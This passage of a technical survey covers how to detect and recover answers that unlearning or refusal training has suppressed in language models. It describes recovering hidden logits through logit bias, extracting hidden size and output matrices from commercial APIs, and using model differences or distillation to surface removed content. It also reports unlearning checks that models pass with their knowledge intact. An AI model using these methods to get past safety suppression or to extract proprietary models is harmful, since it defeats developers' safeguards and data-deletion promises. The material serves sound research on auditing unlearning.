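About two-thirds of NPO's effect on GPT-2 is general damage, possibly because training made city names less likely in answer to any question about a birthplace. Without a control group, a tester would overstate the specific effect almost threefold. The specific effect is still clearly different from zero for every unlearned model, including the RMU model, which shows almost no general damage.

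NPO can also overshoot the never-taught level, even though its push against an answer weakens as the answer becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, the value Kaleem used, the push is still at half strength after the answer's log-probability has fallen by 11 nats, which makes the size of the drop less surprising.

Mistakes in the evaluation can also lower the measured probabilities. In the earlier version of the study, a bug in how the software padded short prompts gave one correct answer a log probability of −3.94 nats instead of −0.0012. It also reduced GPT-2's measured accuracy on retained facts from 100 per cent to 33 per cent.

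Larger models can show the same trace, at least when developers create it deliberately. *ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to prove ownership of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The method suppresses the answers to 100 chosen questions until their average probability is about 10^-17, or −39 nats. To check whether someone has copied the model, the owner tests whether the suspect model gives these answers a probability below 0.001. The owner doesn't need to compare it with a model that never learned the answers, because the chosen questions are ones that models normally answer with confidence. An unrelated Llama-3-8B gave such answers an average probability of 0.38.

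The trace fades with further training. After 20,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary chat data, the test succeeded for only 23 per cent of the answers. A normal probability therefore doesn't rule out earlier unlearning.

### Using a low probability to find an unknown answer

All of these tests require the tester to already know the answer. Nobody seems to have shown that a tester can find an unknown answer by looking for tokens with abnormally low probabilities. Most of GPT-2's 50,000 tokens make no sense as a birthplace, so a very low log-probability does not stand out by itself. A tester would have to compare each token's log-probability with its value in a model that was never taught the answer. Even then, Kaleem's control group suggests that the log-probabilities of the wrong cities might fall by 10 nats or more. A direct test would check, for each person, whether the true city's log-probability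 fell further than those of the other 11 cities, but Kaleem measured only the true city.

In the closest experiment, from the 2025 benchmark *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues made Llama-2-7B unlearn a single question and answer, then tried to pick that question out of five without using the answer. Choosing the question with the highest loss was right 19.8 per cent of the time, and a version that also sampled answers was right 22.7 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random guess. A test that used gradients, which requires access to the weights, was right 99 per cent of the time, but it relied on knowing which added weights had done the unlearning. The loss tests did not examine individual low-ranked tokens, so a better test of output probabilities might succeed.

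Other work finds traces of unlearning without recovering an answer from low-probability tokens. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, detect from a model's outputs that it has undergone unlearning. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, use only the text of a model's refusals to identify which questions it has unlearned, but not the answers.

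Unknown text is easier to recover with two versions of a model than with one. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared log-probabilities from before and after the removal of a set of passages. Given the first half of each MUSE passage, they recovered the second half exactly in 22 per cent of cases with Phi-1.5, up from 10 per cent with the original model alone. With Llama-2-7B, the share rose only from 38 to 44 per cent. The later model in these tests had never been trained on the passages, so the information came from the difference between the two models and not from a suppressed token in one.

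### Facts that remain in new wording

Unlearning can also leave an answer too likely. Yang and Yeung studied this with nine open models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and five random seeds each, for 45 combinations, or "cells". In each cell, a model learned eight invented facts, four to forget later and four to keep. A matching never-taught model went through the same training without the four facts to forget. Yang and Yeung then applied several unlearning methods at different settings, producing 820 unlearned models.

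A common way to judge such models is to compare their output distributions with those of a never-taught model, using the wording from training. Yang and Yeung tested models that passed this check on paraphrases and found that they no longer resembled the never-taught model. Their average loss (negative log-probability) on the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than the never-taught model's, which means the facts were about 17 times as likely as if the models had never learned them.

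This figure shows the opposite of over-suppression, although Kaleem cites it as the same phenomenon. Kaleem's forgotten answers have a lower probability than in a never-taught model, while the answers measured here have a lower loss and therefore a higher probability. Yang and Yeung also report a result closer to Kaleem's, in which gradient ascent and NPO over-forget by pushing the loss on forgotten facts far above the never-taught level.

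Yang and Yeung compared these methods with two that try to restore the earlier distribution. One trains the model to imitate its original base model on questions about the forgotten facts. The other subtracts from the weights the change that learning only those facts would cause. At similar levels of forgetting, both came about twice as close to the never-taught model as the other methods did. However, this comparison used the wording from training, a practice Yang and Yeung criticise.

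The same unlearning method can leave an answer's probability above or below that of a model that never learned it. Yang and Yeung trained models with gradient ascent, NPO or imitation of the base model, and 77 to 87 per cent of them still showed knowledge of the forgotten facts when tested with new wording. The settings varied widely, including the weight on retained facts, so some runs probably left the answer's probability too high and others pushed it too low. A tester should therefore look for deviations in both directions and try more than one wording.

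### A screen that needs no never-taught model

Developers rarely have a never-taught model, so Yang and Yeung designed a test for leftover knowledge that works without one:

1. For each forgotten fact in new wording, compute the unlearned model's loss and subtract the base model's loss.
2. Do the same for invented facts of the same type that no model has ever learned.
3. Reject the model if the differences for the forgotten facts rank significantly below the others.

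Suppose unlearning damages a model and adds 1 nat to its loss on every invented fact. If a forgotten fact had a loss of 9 nats in the base model and has 7 now, its loss has changed by −2, compared with +1 for a never-learned fact. This difference shows that the model still has some knowledge of the forgotten fact despite the damage. The never-learned facts serve the same purpose as Kaleem's control group.

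The screen needs enough never-learned facts to reach statistical significance. Four forgotten and four never-learned facts can split the ranks between them in 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Correcting for 20 candidate models requires a p-value of at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025, so the screen could not reject any of the 820 models with only four never-learned facts. With 16, there are 4,845 ways to split the ranks, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to about 0.0002, and the screen rejected 498 models.

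Yang and Yeung checked the screen on models whose knowledge was already established. It rejected the model that still knew the facts in all 45 cells and accepted the never-taught model in 44. However, passing the screen is weak evidence of removal because it tests for a deviation in only one direction. Among the 322 models that passed, the typical gap between forgotten and never-learned facts was still 1.93 nats.

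### Variation between never-taught models

Even two never-taught models differ from each other. Yang and Yeung trained a never-taught model three times in one experimental condition for each of the five model families and compared the runs' losses on individual facts. They used the 90th percentile of the differences as the margin within which two models count as equivalent. This margin ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across the families, with a median of 0.93. Under the median margin, only 28 per cent of the models that passed the screen were equivalent to a never-taught model.

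A gap of 2 nats on one fact may therefore be due to this variation alone. Averages are more reliable, and Kaleem's gaps of 8 to 61 nats over 48 people are much larger than the variation. But a person asking for deletion would care about individual facts.

Fixed pass marks also work badly. Yang and Yeung first required a loss of at most 0.5 nats on retained facts and set a similar limit on damage remaining after relearning. The never-taught model passed the full test in only 1 of 45 cells. Even the model that had learned all the facts failed the retained-facts limit in 41 cells, because the training had not taught the facts well enough.

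They then set new limits relative to the never-taught model and the variation between retrainings. This time, 38 of the 820 unlearned models passed, in 15 of the 45 cells. But 29 of them came from the Qwen family, which had the widest margin. When they applied the narrowest margin to every family, only four passed.

### When the retained data imply the answer

The screen assumes that a model that never learned the forgotten facts would give them about the same probability as any other invented facts. This assumption fails if the retained data contain clues. Suppose a developer removes a sentence about the language an author writes in. If the remaining text describes her childhood in Oslo, a never-taught model would give "Norwegian" a much higher probability than if the text had no information about her. The right target for unlearning therefore depends on the remaining text.

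A tester without the never-taught model might see the same numbers in both cases, including the same losses on never-learned facts. Yang and Yeung prove that, under certain assumptions, no rule that uses only these numbers can choose a suitable model in both cases. Such a rule exists only if the numbers determine the never-taught level.

In TOFU, for example, the retrained reference, a version of Phi-1.5, has a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the answers to be forgotten, compared with about 8 nats on comparable new questions and answers. Training on the retained authors teaches the model what such answers look like, which also helped the never-taught model in the leak@k tests. The screen rejected all 16 unlearned models with each of three seeds, but by its standard even the retrained reference would appear to remember authors it was never trained on.

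*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) measures the probabilities that models give to the informative tokens in TOFU answers, which carry the facts. A Llama-3.2-1B retrained without the forgotten authors gave these tokens an average probability of 0.38 to 0.42, compared with about 0.95 for the original model. Unlearning with NPO left the average above the retrained level, at 0.53 to 0.57. Gradient ascent also left it above that level when the model had to forget 10 per cent of the authors, but below it for 5 and 1 per cent. Unlearning therefore does not always push these probabilities below the retrained level.

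Yang and Yeung propose a way to recognise such cases in advance. They put the supporting retained text into the base model's prompt, measure its loss on the forgotten answer, and subtract the loss of the model that learned the fact. A small difference suggests that the answer can be inferred from the retained text. In controlled tests, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true difference and an average error of 1.7 nats. Developers can use it to detect when the never-taught level is not identifiable, but it is too imprecise to replace a never-taught model.

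### Output tests that a model can pass with its knowledge intact

A model can give the forgotten answers about the same probability as a model that was never taught them (the never-taught level) and still retain the knowledge. A model with a penalty of 10 on the forgotten answers' logits had lost no knowledge, yet it passed every output test in 12 of Yang and Yeung's 45 cells. The screen alone accepted this model in 28 cells, but a second check, which rejects models too far from the never-taught level in either direction, rejected it in most of those. The penalty was the same everywhere, so a developer who tuned it for each answer could probably pass more often. Relearning would reveal that the model still had the knowledge.

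Yang and Yeung also built a router that sends any prompt naming a forgotten subject to the base model and everything else to the model that knows the facts. It passed the screen in 10 cells. It failed in the other 35 because the screen detected slight differences in how the two models behave on never-learned facts.

Developers can offer more evidence because they hold both the original and the unlearned model. Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measure the average difference in log-probability between the two models, then check whether it separates the data a user asked to delete from the data to keep. On TOFU, three of 11 methods fell short of their standard of 0.95 AUROC. Gradient ascent was one of them, probably because it also makes retained answers less likely. To fix this, they train the model to widen the gap on the deleted data to 6 nats.

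This shows that the developer treated the deleted data differently, but not that the knowledge is gone. In the full system that Tiwary and colleagues propose, the original model still writes the draft replies. The unlearned model only scores those drafts, and the system discards any draft with too large a gap. Users would see little of the deleted data, but the developer would still run a model that contains all of it.

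*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that image classifiers have the same weakness. Output-based checks accepted models with unchanged internal representations about 97 per cent of the time.

Even near-perfect agreement with a never-taught model doesn't prove that unwanted knowledge is gone. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes training a model that had unwanted knowledge to match a never-taught model's output distributions until the difference was close to zero. When the model was then trained on the forget set, it quickly relearned the unwanted knowledge. A second model, trained to match the same outputs from random starting weights, learned it about as slowly as the never-taught model. The two trained models had almost the same outputs, so the difference in speed must have come from what remained in the first model's weights.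 Goel and colleagues therefore regard tests of a model's answers as the weakest form of assurance and argue that a trustworthy audit requires access to the model's internals.

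## What an API that returns probabilities reveals

Most outside testers work through an API. They cannot see the model's hidden states and have no comparison copy that was never taught the material. An API that returns probabilities as well as text can greatly reduce the sampling they need. A token with a probability of 0.0001 appears about once in 10,000 samples, and measuring that probability to within 10 per cent takes about a million samples. An API that returns full logits gives the exact probability in one request.

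An API that returns probabilities saves more samples the further down the tail an answer lies. Kaleem's suppressed Qwen3 models gave the forgotten answers an average log-probability of about −70 nats, or roughly one appearance in 10^30 samples. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) similarly notes that attackers without logits need several API calls per generated token to estimate probabilities.

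Measuring the probability of a longer answer takes one request per token, because the tester has to supply the earlier tokens each time. OpenAI's API once returned log-probabilities for the prompt's own tokens, so a tester could score a whole known text with a single request. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI removed that option in 2023.

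### What a short list exposes

Commercial APIs that return probabilities have usually returned them only for a short list of the most likely tokens. A top-20 list includes a token with a probability of 0.0001 only if fewer than 20 tokens are more likely. When one token has almost all the probability, the list may include tokens with a probability of 0.000001, but when the probability is spread across many tokens, the twentieth may still have a probability of 0.01, and the list omits everything less likely.

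The table applies this to some traces that training can leave. The first row comes from the earlier refusal example, in which "Here" ended up just below "Sorry". The second is for a hypothetical model that gives its refusal a much higher probability.

| Trace | Probability | Samples per appearance | In a top-20 list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Here", second to a refusal | 0.089 | 11 | Yes |
| "Here", second to a near-certain refusal | 0.00005 | 20,000 | Yes |
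| Answer at GPT-2's never-taught level (−9 nats) | 0.00012 | 8,100 | Usually not |
| Answer at −30 nats | 10^−13 | 10 trillion | No |

A list of the most likely next tokens adds little when a few dozen samples would reveal a compliant opening anyway. It helps most when finding that opening would otherwise take tens of thousands of samples, which one request can replace. Even then, the list shows only that a compliant opening is the next most likely after a refusal, and contains none of the refused content. Researchers have found that access to ranked alternatives raises the share of refused content that testers can recover from refusal-trained models.

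The last two cases look identical in a short list. If the twentieth and last token listed has a log-probability of −7 nats, the tester learns only that the answer's log-probability is below −7.

A flattened distribution is an exception, because an old answer that keeps a tiny lead still comes first on the list.

### Looking up a chosen token

Some APIs also accept a logit bias, a number that the user adds to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. Developers use it to block unwanted words or steer the output. In 2024, two research groups showed that a user could recover the whole distribution by combining logit bias with a short list of log-probabilities.

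The five-city model after the penalty illustrates how. Suppose an API returns the top two log-probabilities. A plain request gives London at −0.18 and Rome at −2.18. A second request adds 10 to the logit for Paris, and returns Paris at −0.36 and London at −1.36. With the bias, Paris is 1 nat above London, so without it Paris must be 9 nats below, at −9.18. For any token *i*, bias *B* and reference token *r*,

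$$\log p_i = \log p'_i - B - \log p'_r + \log p_r$$

where the primes mark values from the biased request.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) calculated how many requests it would take to repeat this for every token. Each request for a top-*k* list gives *k* − 1 new values, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 requests with a top-5 list. OpenAI's API gave slightly different results for identical requests, as if several versions of the model were answering. Allowing for four versions raised the estimate to 133,000 requests.

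A tester who already had a candidate token needed only two requests to check it, so a short list of probabilities with logit bias was nearly as good as full logits for confirming an answer. To find an unknown answer, the tester still had to go through the vocabulary and then work out which of thousands of low-ranked tokens mattered.

### Why low-ranked logits are not independent

The output matrix turns a hidden vector of *d* numbers into *v* logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Because *d* is much smaller than *v*, the logits cannot vary freely. Suppose that the five-city model has a hidden vector of only two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and that its output matrix gives these logits:

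| Token | Logit | Value when *h*₁ = *h*₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3*h*₁ + *h*₂ | 4 |
| London | *h*₁ + 2*h*₂ | 3 |
| Rome | *h*₂ | 1 |
| Cairo | *h*₁ − *h*₂ | 0 |
| Oslo | −*h*₁ − *h*₂ | −2 |

Logits of 4 for Paris and 3 for London are possible only if both hidden numbers are 1, which fixes the other three logits. A tester can learn the pattern without seeing the matrix, using any two outputs that are not multiples of each other, because every other output is a weighted sum of those two.

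A model's logit vectors generally lie in a *d*-dimensional subspace of the *v*-dimensional space, a restriction called the softmax bottleneck. It also applies to log-probabilities once the tester subtracts their average over the vocabulary, which removes the constant that the softmax introduces. With a hidden size *d* of 4,096 and a vocabulary *v* of 100,000, about 4 per cent of the logits determine the rest. Finlayson and colleagues used this to reduce the number of requests needed for a full output from tens of thousands to about 800, after first collecting enough full outputs to learn the subspace.

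An unusually low logit can be a side effect of training that targeted a different token. Suppose that training lowers Paris from 4 to −6 by changing the hidden vector, and keeps London at 3. The only solution is *h*₁ = −3 and *h*₂ = 3, which raises Rome to 3 and Oslo to 0, and lowers Cairo to −6. Cairo becomes 6 nats less likely relative to London, although training didn't target it. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leave much more freedom to change one logit without changing others, but side effects can still occur. They may explain part of the general damage that Kaleem measured with the control group.

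Some tokens rank low for reasons unrelated to training against an answer. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a token can't rank first, whatever the prompt, if its row in the output matrix is a weighted average of other tokens' rows. Its logit is then the same weighted average of their logits, so it can never exceed the highest of them.

A penalty applied outside the network, by contrast, breaks the pattern. If the API returns −6 for Paris, 3 for London and 1 for Rome, the last two values imply that both hidden numbers are 1 and that the network's own logit for Paris was 4. A tester who had learned the pattern from unpenalised prompts could detect the penalty and calculate the original logit. This follows from the algebra, but neither of the 2024 papers tested it on suppressed answers. The method would fail if the same penalty applied to every prompt, because the tester would learn the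 penalty as part of the pattern. It would also fail if training had changed the hidden vector, because the low logit would then fit the pattern.

The order of the tail is also heavily constrained. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which seven tokens have 5,040 possible orders, but a random matrix with three dimensions can produce only 352 of them. The researchers also took 100 full rankings from Pythia 70M, a small open model. After one further training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of those rankings. Almost any training changes the order of the tail, so a small change in a token's rank is poor evidence of unlearning.

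### Measuring a hidden model's size

A tester can use the same structure to find the model's hidden size, *d*. As the tester collects full outputs for different prompts, the number of linearly independent outputs rises to *d* and then stops. Singular value decomposition, which measures how much a set of vectors varies in each independent direction, shows this as a sharp drop after the *d*-th singular value.

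Carlini and colleagues checked the method on six open models. The result was exact or off by one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model makes effective use of only 757 dimensions. They then tested five OpenAI models, with the company's permission:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
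| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. Carlini and colleagues recovered the output matrix for only the first two models, and only up to an unknown mixing of its columns. The recovered matrix spans the same subspace as the original, so it is enough to calculate missing logits, but it does not reveal the hidden vectors in their original form or any earlier layer.

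Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, though nobody confirmed this. They reasoned that developers usually choose powers of two and that a few hundred faulty outputs would inflate the count.

The count can also overstate how much information the outputs carry. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that if information passes through a narrow nonlinear layer earlier in the network, the outputs can span more dimensions than their content needs. A provider can also fake the count. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to be 1,024 dimensions wide by adding random dimensions that barely affected its predictions.

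### Structure across prompts

The softmax bottleneck concerns one next-token distribution at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for a similar pattern across whole passages. They built a large table in which each row was the beginning of a text, or "history", and each column paired a continuation, or "future", with a possible next token. Each entry was the token's logit after that history and future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

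The experiments used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures and covered five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. To keep the table manageable, it included only the 50 tokens most likely to follow each future. Results were similar for OLMo-1b, a small open model, with 50 randomly chosen tokens. Nearly all randomly chosen tokens come from the tail, so the pattern is not limited to likely tokens.

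The singular values of these tables fell roughly as a power law:

$$\sigma_i \approx C\, i^{-\alpha}$$

If the exponent α is above 0.5, a fixed number of dimensions can approximate the table to a given accuracy, however large the table is. Below 0.5, the number of dimensions has to grow with the table. The exponent was 0.536 for OLMo-7b and 0.374 for an untrained OLMo-1b, so the structure comes from training and not just from the architecture.

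The exponent is only slightly above 0.5, however, and Golowich and colleagues note that it tends to fall slightly as tables get larger. Even if it stays at 0.536, the approximation improves very slowly. For a very large table, the error after *r* dimensions is proportional to *r* to the power −0.036, so halving it would take more than 200 million times as many dimensions.

Still, the structure was strong enough to generate text. Golowich and colleagues expressed a target prompt as a weighted combination of other prompts, then chose each new token using the same combination of those prompts' logits. Over 15 tokens, the resulting distributions were closer to OLMo-1b's than an earlier training checkpoint's were. The method also worked, though less well, when the other prompts were scrambled text. To find the weights, they first had to query the model on the target prompt.

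Logits for one prompt can carry information about a model's response to another. If this also applies to suppressed answers, logits for apparently unrelated prompts might contain traces of them. Golowich and colleagues suggest that their method might bypass prompt filters, but they did not test this or examine unlearned content.

A second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), proves that an algorithm can learn an approximate copy of such a model from a manageable number of logit queries. The proof requires the approximation error to fall as a high inverse power of the number of dimensions. In measurements on OLMo2-1b, the error fell as roughly the power −0.1, so halving it would take about a thousand times as many dimensions. The guarantee therefore doesn't yet cover the measured models.

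### Comparing outputs before and after unlearning

Probabilities reveal more when a tester has them for two versions of a model. Wu and colleagues used this to recover passages of news text after exact unlearning, in which the developer retrains the model without the forget set. Their method scores each candidate token by extending the difference between the versions:

$$s = \log p_{\text{after}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}})$$

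With *w* at 1, the score is the original model's log-probability. A larger *w* favours tokens that became less likely when the developer removed the data. Suppose that the original model gives London 0.40 and Paris 0.30, and the retrained one gives London 0.60 and Paris 0.05. With *w* at 2, the score is the logarithm of a ratio, the square of the original model's probability divided by the retrained model's probability. This ratio is 1.8 for Paris and 0.27 for London, so Paris scores higher although neither model ranks it first.

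Wu and colleagues set *w* to 2 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama-2-7B. They excluded tokens whose probability under the original model was less than 1/100,000 of the most likely token's, because differences deep in the tail produced incoherent text. Cut-offs as high as 1/1,000 also gave good results, which suggests that much of the useful information was in tokens ranked fairly close to the top.

The table shows how often they recovered the rest of a text exactly. For TOFU they supplied the question, and for ordinary biology papers from the WMDP collection they supplied the first half of each sentence.

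| Text | Model | Retrained model alone | Original model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9%–1.1% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

In the third row, the lower figure counts only exact matches and the higher one includes near-exact matches. On invented patient records, comparing the two models recovered 21 per cent exactly, compared with 14 per cent for the original alone and none for the retrained one. Much of what the comparison recovered could be recovered from the original alone. The gain from comparing them was largest when the original had memorised the text only moderately, and it shrank with further training.

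Two defences helped little. Adding unrelated data to the retraining, up to ten times the size of the forget set, reduced recovery only slightly. Adding noise to the training updates could reduce recovery to about the original model's level, but at that noise level the retrained model had lost most of what it should have retained.

Wu and colleagues argue that an API user could run the same comparison with logits saved before the unlearning. This would be harder than in their experiments, where they had both models. Each next-token distribution depends on the exact preceding text, so the user would need saved logits for every prefix of the recovered text.

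Comparing full outputs from two dates can also reveal what kind of change a provider made. Finlayson and colleagues explain that if the logits change but their subspace doesn't, the provider probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the subspace changes too, the output matrix has changed. Neither result would identify the content the provider wanted to remove.

### What restrictions take away

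Capping the number of token probabilities an API returns hides the rest of the distribution if users have no way to bring other tokens into the list. A top-20 list gives 20 values, but the hidden vector behind them has thousands of unknown numbers, so the list cannot determine the remaining probabilities. However, an answer in second place stays visible even in a top-2 list.

An API that returns only the order of the tokens, without their values, still reveals information about the model. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues found that full rankings are enough to reconstruct the output matrix approximately, although a small enough *k* prevents this. A full ranking would also show that an answer had dropped to last place.

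OpenAI separated logit bias from log-probabilities after Carlini and colleagues reported their results, so users can no longer look up a chosen token in two requests. But a user with logit bias alone can still find how much bias a token needs to become the top choice. Carlini and colleagues' best method for doing this took 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 when they also had the top five log-probabilities. For a single candidate, halving the range of possible values with each request would locate a gap of up to 100 nats to within 0.1 nats in about ten requests. The separation therefore makes mapping the whole vocabulary take many more requests, but a user can still confirm one answer with only a few. Removing logit bias entirely would close this route but also prevent its legitimate uses. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no other way to recover full outputs.

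If an API rounds probabilities to three decimal places, everything below 0.0005 (−7.6 nats) becomes zero, so a token at −9 nats can't be distinguished from one at −30. If it rounds log-probabilities to two decimal places instead, each probability can still be recovered to within about half a per cent, however small it is. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places did not hinder the copying of simple classifiers. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than an attack using only the predicted labels. These classifiers had few possible outputs, so the results are weak evidence about a language model's tail.

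Noise affects ranks more than large gaps. If a provider adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every logit, two tokens separated by a gap Δ keep their order with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.5, two tail tokens 0.01 nats apart keep their order 50.6 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Two tokens 3 nats apart keep it 99.999 per cent of the time. Noise that leaves the top answer alone can therefore scramble most of the tail's order, but it cannot hide an answer that training has pushed down by 20 nats.

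Users can also reduce the noise by averaging repeated requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, prove that if every request gets fresh noise, *M* repeats can reduce the worst-case error variance to σ²/*M* and no further. A hundred requests would cut noise of 2 nats to 0.2. A provider can prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same input, which forces the user to find different inputs with nearly identical logits. Wang and colleagues stress that their bound covers only the recovery of logits for a single input. Noise hinders a tester much less when the tester averages over many answers. With independent noise of 2 nats on each answer, the average over Kaleem's 48 forgotten people would be off by about 0.3 nats, far less than the gaps from the never-taught level.

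## What a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities

Someone who can collect many of a model's output probabilities can also train another model on them. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. Text outputs provide only hard labels, the single token the teacher produced at each step, while probabilities provide soft labels, which also cover tokens the teacher almost never produces. A student trained on soft labels might therefore learn content that a safety intervention has pushed into the tail of the teacher's distribution.

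Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, showed that soft labels can teach a student about something missing from its training data. They removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set of handwritten digits and trained it on a teacher network's probabilities for the remaining images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its mistakes occurred because its bias for 3, a constant added to that digit's logit, was much too low. With the bias raised by 3.5, the student missed only 14 threes. That result is slightly optimistic, because Hinton and colleagues chose 3.5 to give the best results on the test set itself.

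The student learned about 3s from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. One image of a 2 might have a one in a million probability of being a 3 and a one in a billion probability of being a 7, while another 2 might have the reverse. The 2s that look more like 3s get a higher probability of being a 3. In a harder version, the student saw only 7s and 8s during training. It classified 53 per cent of all test digits correctly, and 87 per cent after a similar correction to the constants for 7 and 8.

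### How temperature brings in the tail

A probability of one in a million has almost no effect on ordinary training. Hinton and colleagues therefore used a temperature *t* during training, dividing the teacher's logits *v* and the student's logits *u* by *t* before the softmax. If this gives soft labels *p* from the teacher and probabilities *q* from the student, the loss is

$$L = -t^2\sum_i p_i \ln q_i \;-\; \lambda \ln q^{*}_y$$

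The second term is optional and rewards the correct answer *y*. It uses *q\** computed at a temperature of 1, and λ sets its weight. The factor *t*² keeps the two terms in balance as the temperature rises, because the gradients from the soft labels shrink roughly as 1/*t*².

If the student matches the teacher except for a small error δ in one token's logit, the first term rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\delta^2$$

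At a temperature of 1, an error on a tail token therefore costs almost nothing. The table shows this for the five-city example after the penalty, where the logit for Paris is −6 and the logit for London is 3:

| Temperature | Soft label for London | Soft label for Paris | Cost of an error on London, relative to Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.839 | 0.0001 | 1,300 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.060 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 0.239 | 0.152 | 1.4 |

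At very high temperatures, the gradient on each logit approaches (*u*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)/*N*, where *N* is the number of tokens and each model's logits are shifted to average zero. Every token then counts equally, so in a vocabulary of 50,000, the top 20 would account for only 0.04 per cent of the total weight.

Learning from the tail doesn't always help the student. Hinton and colleagues point out that ordinary training barely constrains very negative logits, so they may be mostly noise. When their student had only 30 units in each hidden layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, which suggests that a small student does better by ignoring much of the tail. With 300 or more units per layer, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results.

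### Recovering facts the student never saw

A student could work out what threes look like because they share curves and strokes with other digits, but a random fact has no such connection to other facts. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether soft labels carry random facts too. They trained teachers on inputs with randomly assigned labels, gave students the teacher's soft labels for some of those inputs, and tested the students on the rest. In a small example with 20 possible labels, a student trained on the correct labels for 60 per cent of the inputs scored about 6 per cent on the rest, close to guessing. A student trained on soft labels for the same inputs scored about 66 per cent.

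In the simplest case, the teacher has 1,600 weights and no hidden layers, and has memorised random yes-or-no labels for 2,400 inputs. Its logit for each input is a weighted sum of the input's 1,600 numbers, so each logit gives the student one linear equation in the 1,600 unknown weights. With logits for 1,600 of the inputs, the student can solve for the weights and reproduce the other 800 labels perfectly. A student with only the yes-or-no labels for those inputs could not do this.

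Behrens and Zdeborová call the point at which this becomes possible the identifiability threshold. If *n* is the number of memorised facts, *d* the number of weights and ρ the fraction of facts for which the student has soft labels, the threshold is

$$\rho n \ge d, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{n}{d} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}$$

For ρ of 0.8, the formula gives 1.25, and the measured value was 1.26. Such a teacher can memorise at most about two random labels per weight, so the student needs soft labels for at least half of the examples that a teacher at capacity has memorised. Below the threshold, the student still does somewhat better than chance. With more possible labels, each soft label contains more numbers, and the measured fraction that a student needs gets smaller.

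Networks with a hidden layer behave less smoothly. In one test with 100 possible labels, students received soft labels for 65 per cent of 100,000 memorised inputs. Partway through training, their accuracy jumped to 100 per cent on all the inputs, including those they had not seen. At that point they went from fitting individual soft labels to reproducing the teacher's whole function.

Temperature determines what the student copies from the teacher. Behrens and Zdeborová showed this with a small transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113. They stopped training the teacher when it had memorised its 3,830 examples but had not yet learned to add. At a temperature of 10, students given enough soft labels correctly answered all the memorised examples held out from their own training, but were as bad as the teacher at new sums. At 0.1, the soft labels were almost identical to hard labels,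 the students' results no longer depended on the teacher, and some students learned to add.

The test closest to a language-model setting used GPT-2. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each paired with one of 1,000 random labels, and produced soft labels at a temperature of 20. Random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time.

| Sequences with soft labels | Sequences held out | Accuracy on held-out sequences | Facts recovered (approximate) |
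|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 4,800 | 21.3% | 1,020 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 52.4% | 1,570 |
| 4,800 | 1,200 | 65.2% | 780 |

No student recovered everything. Behrens and Zdeborová don't report how accurately the teacher had memorised the sequences, so the teacher's errors may explain part of the shortfall. The set-up also differs from ordinary text generation because they gave GPT-2 a separate output layer with 1,000 labels in place of its vocabulary.

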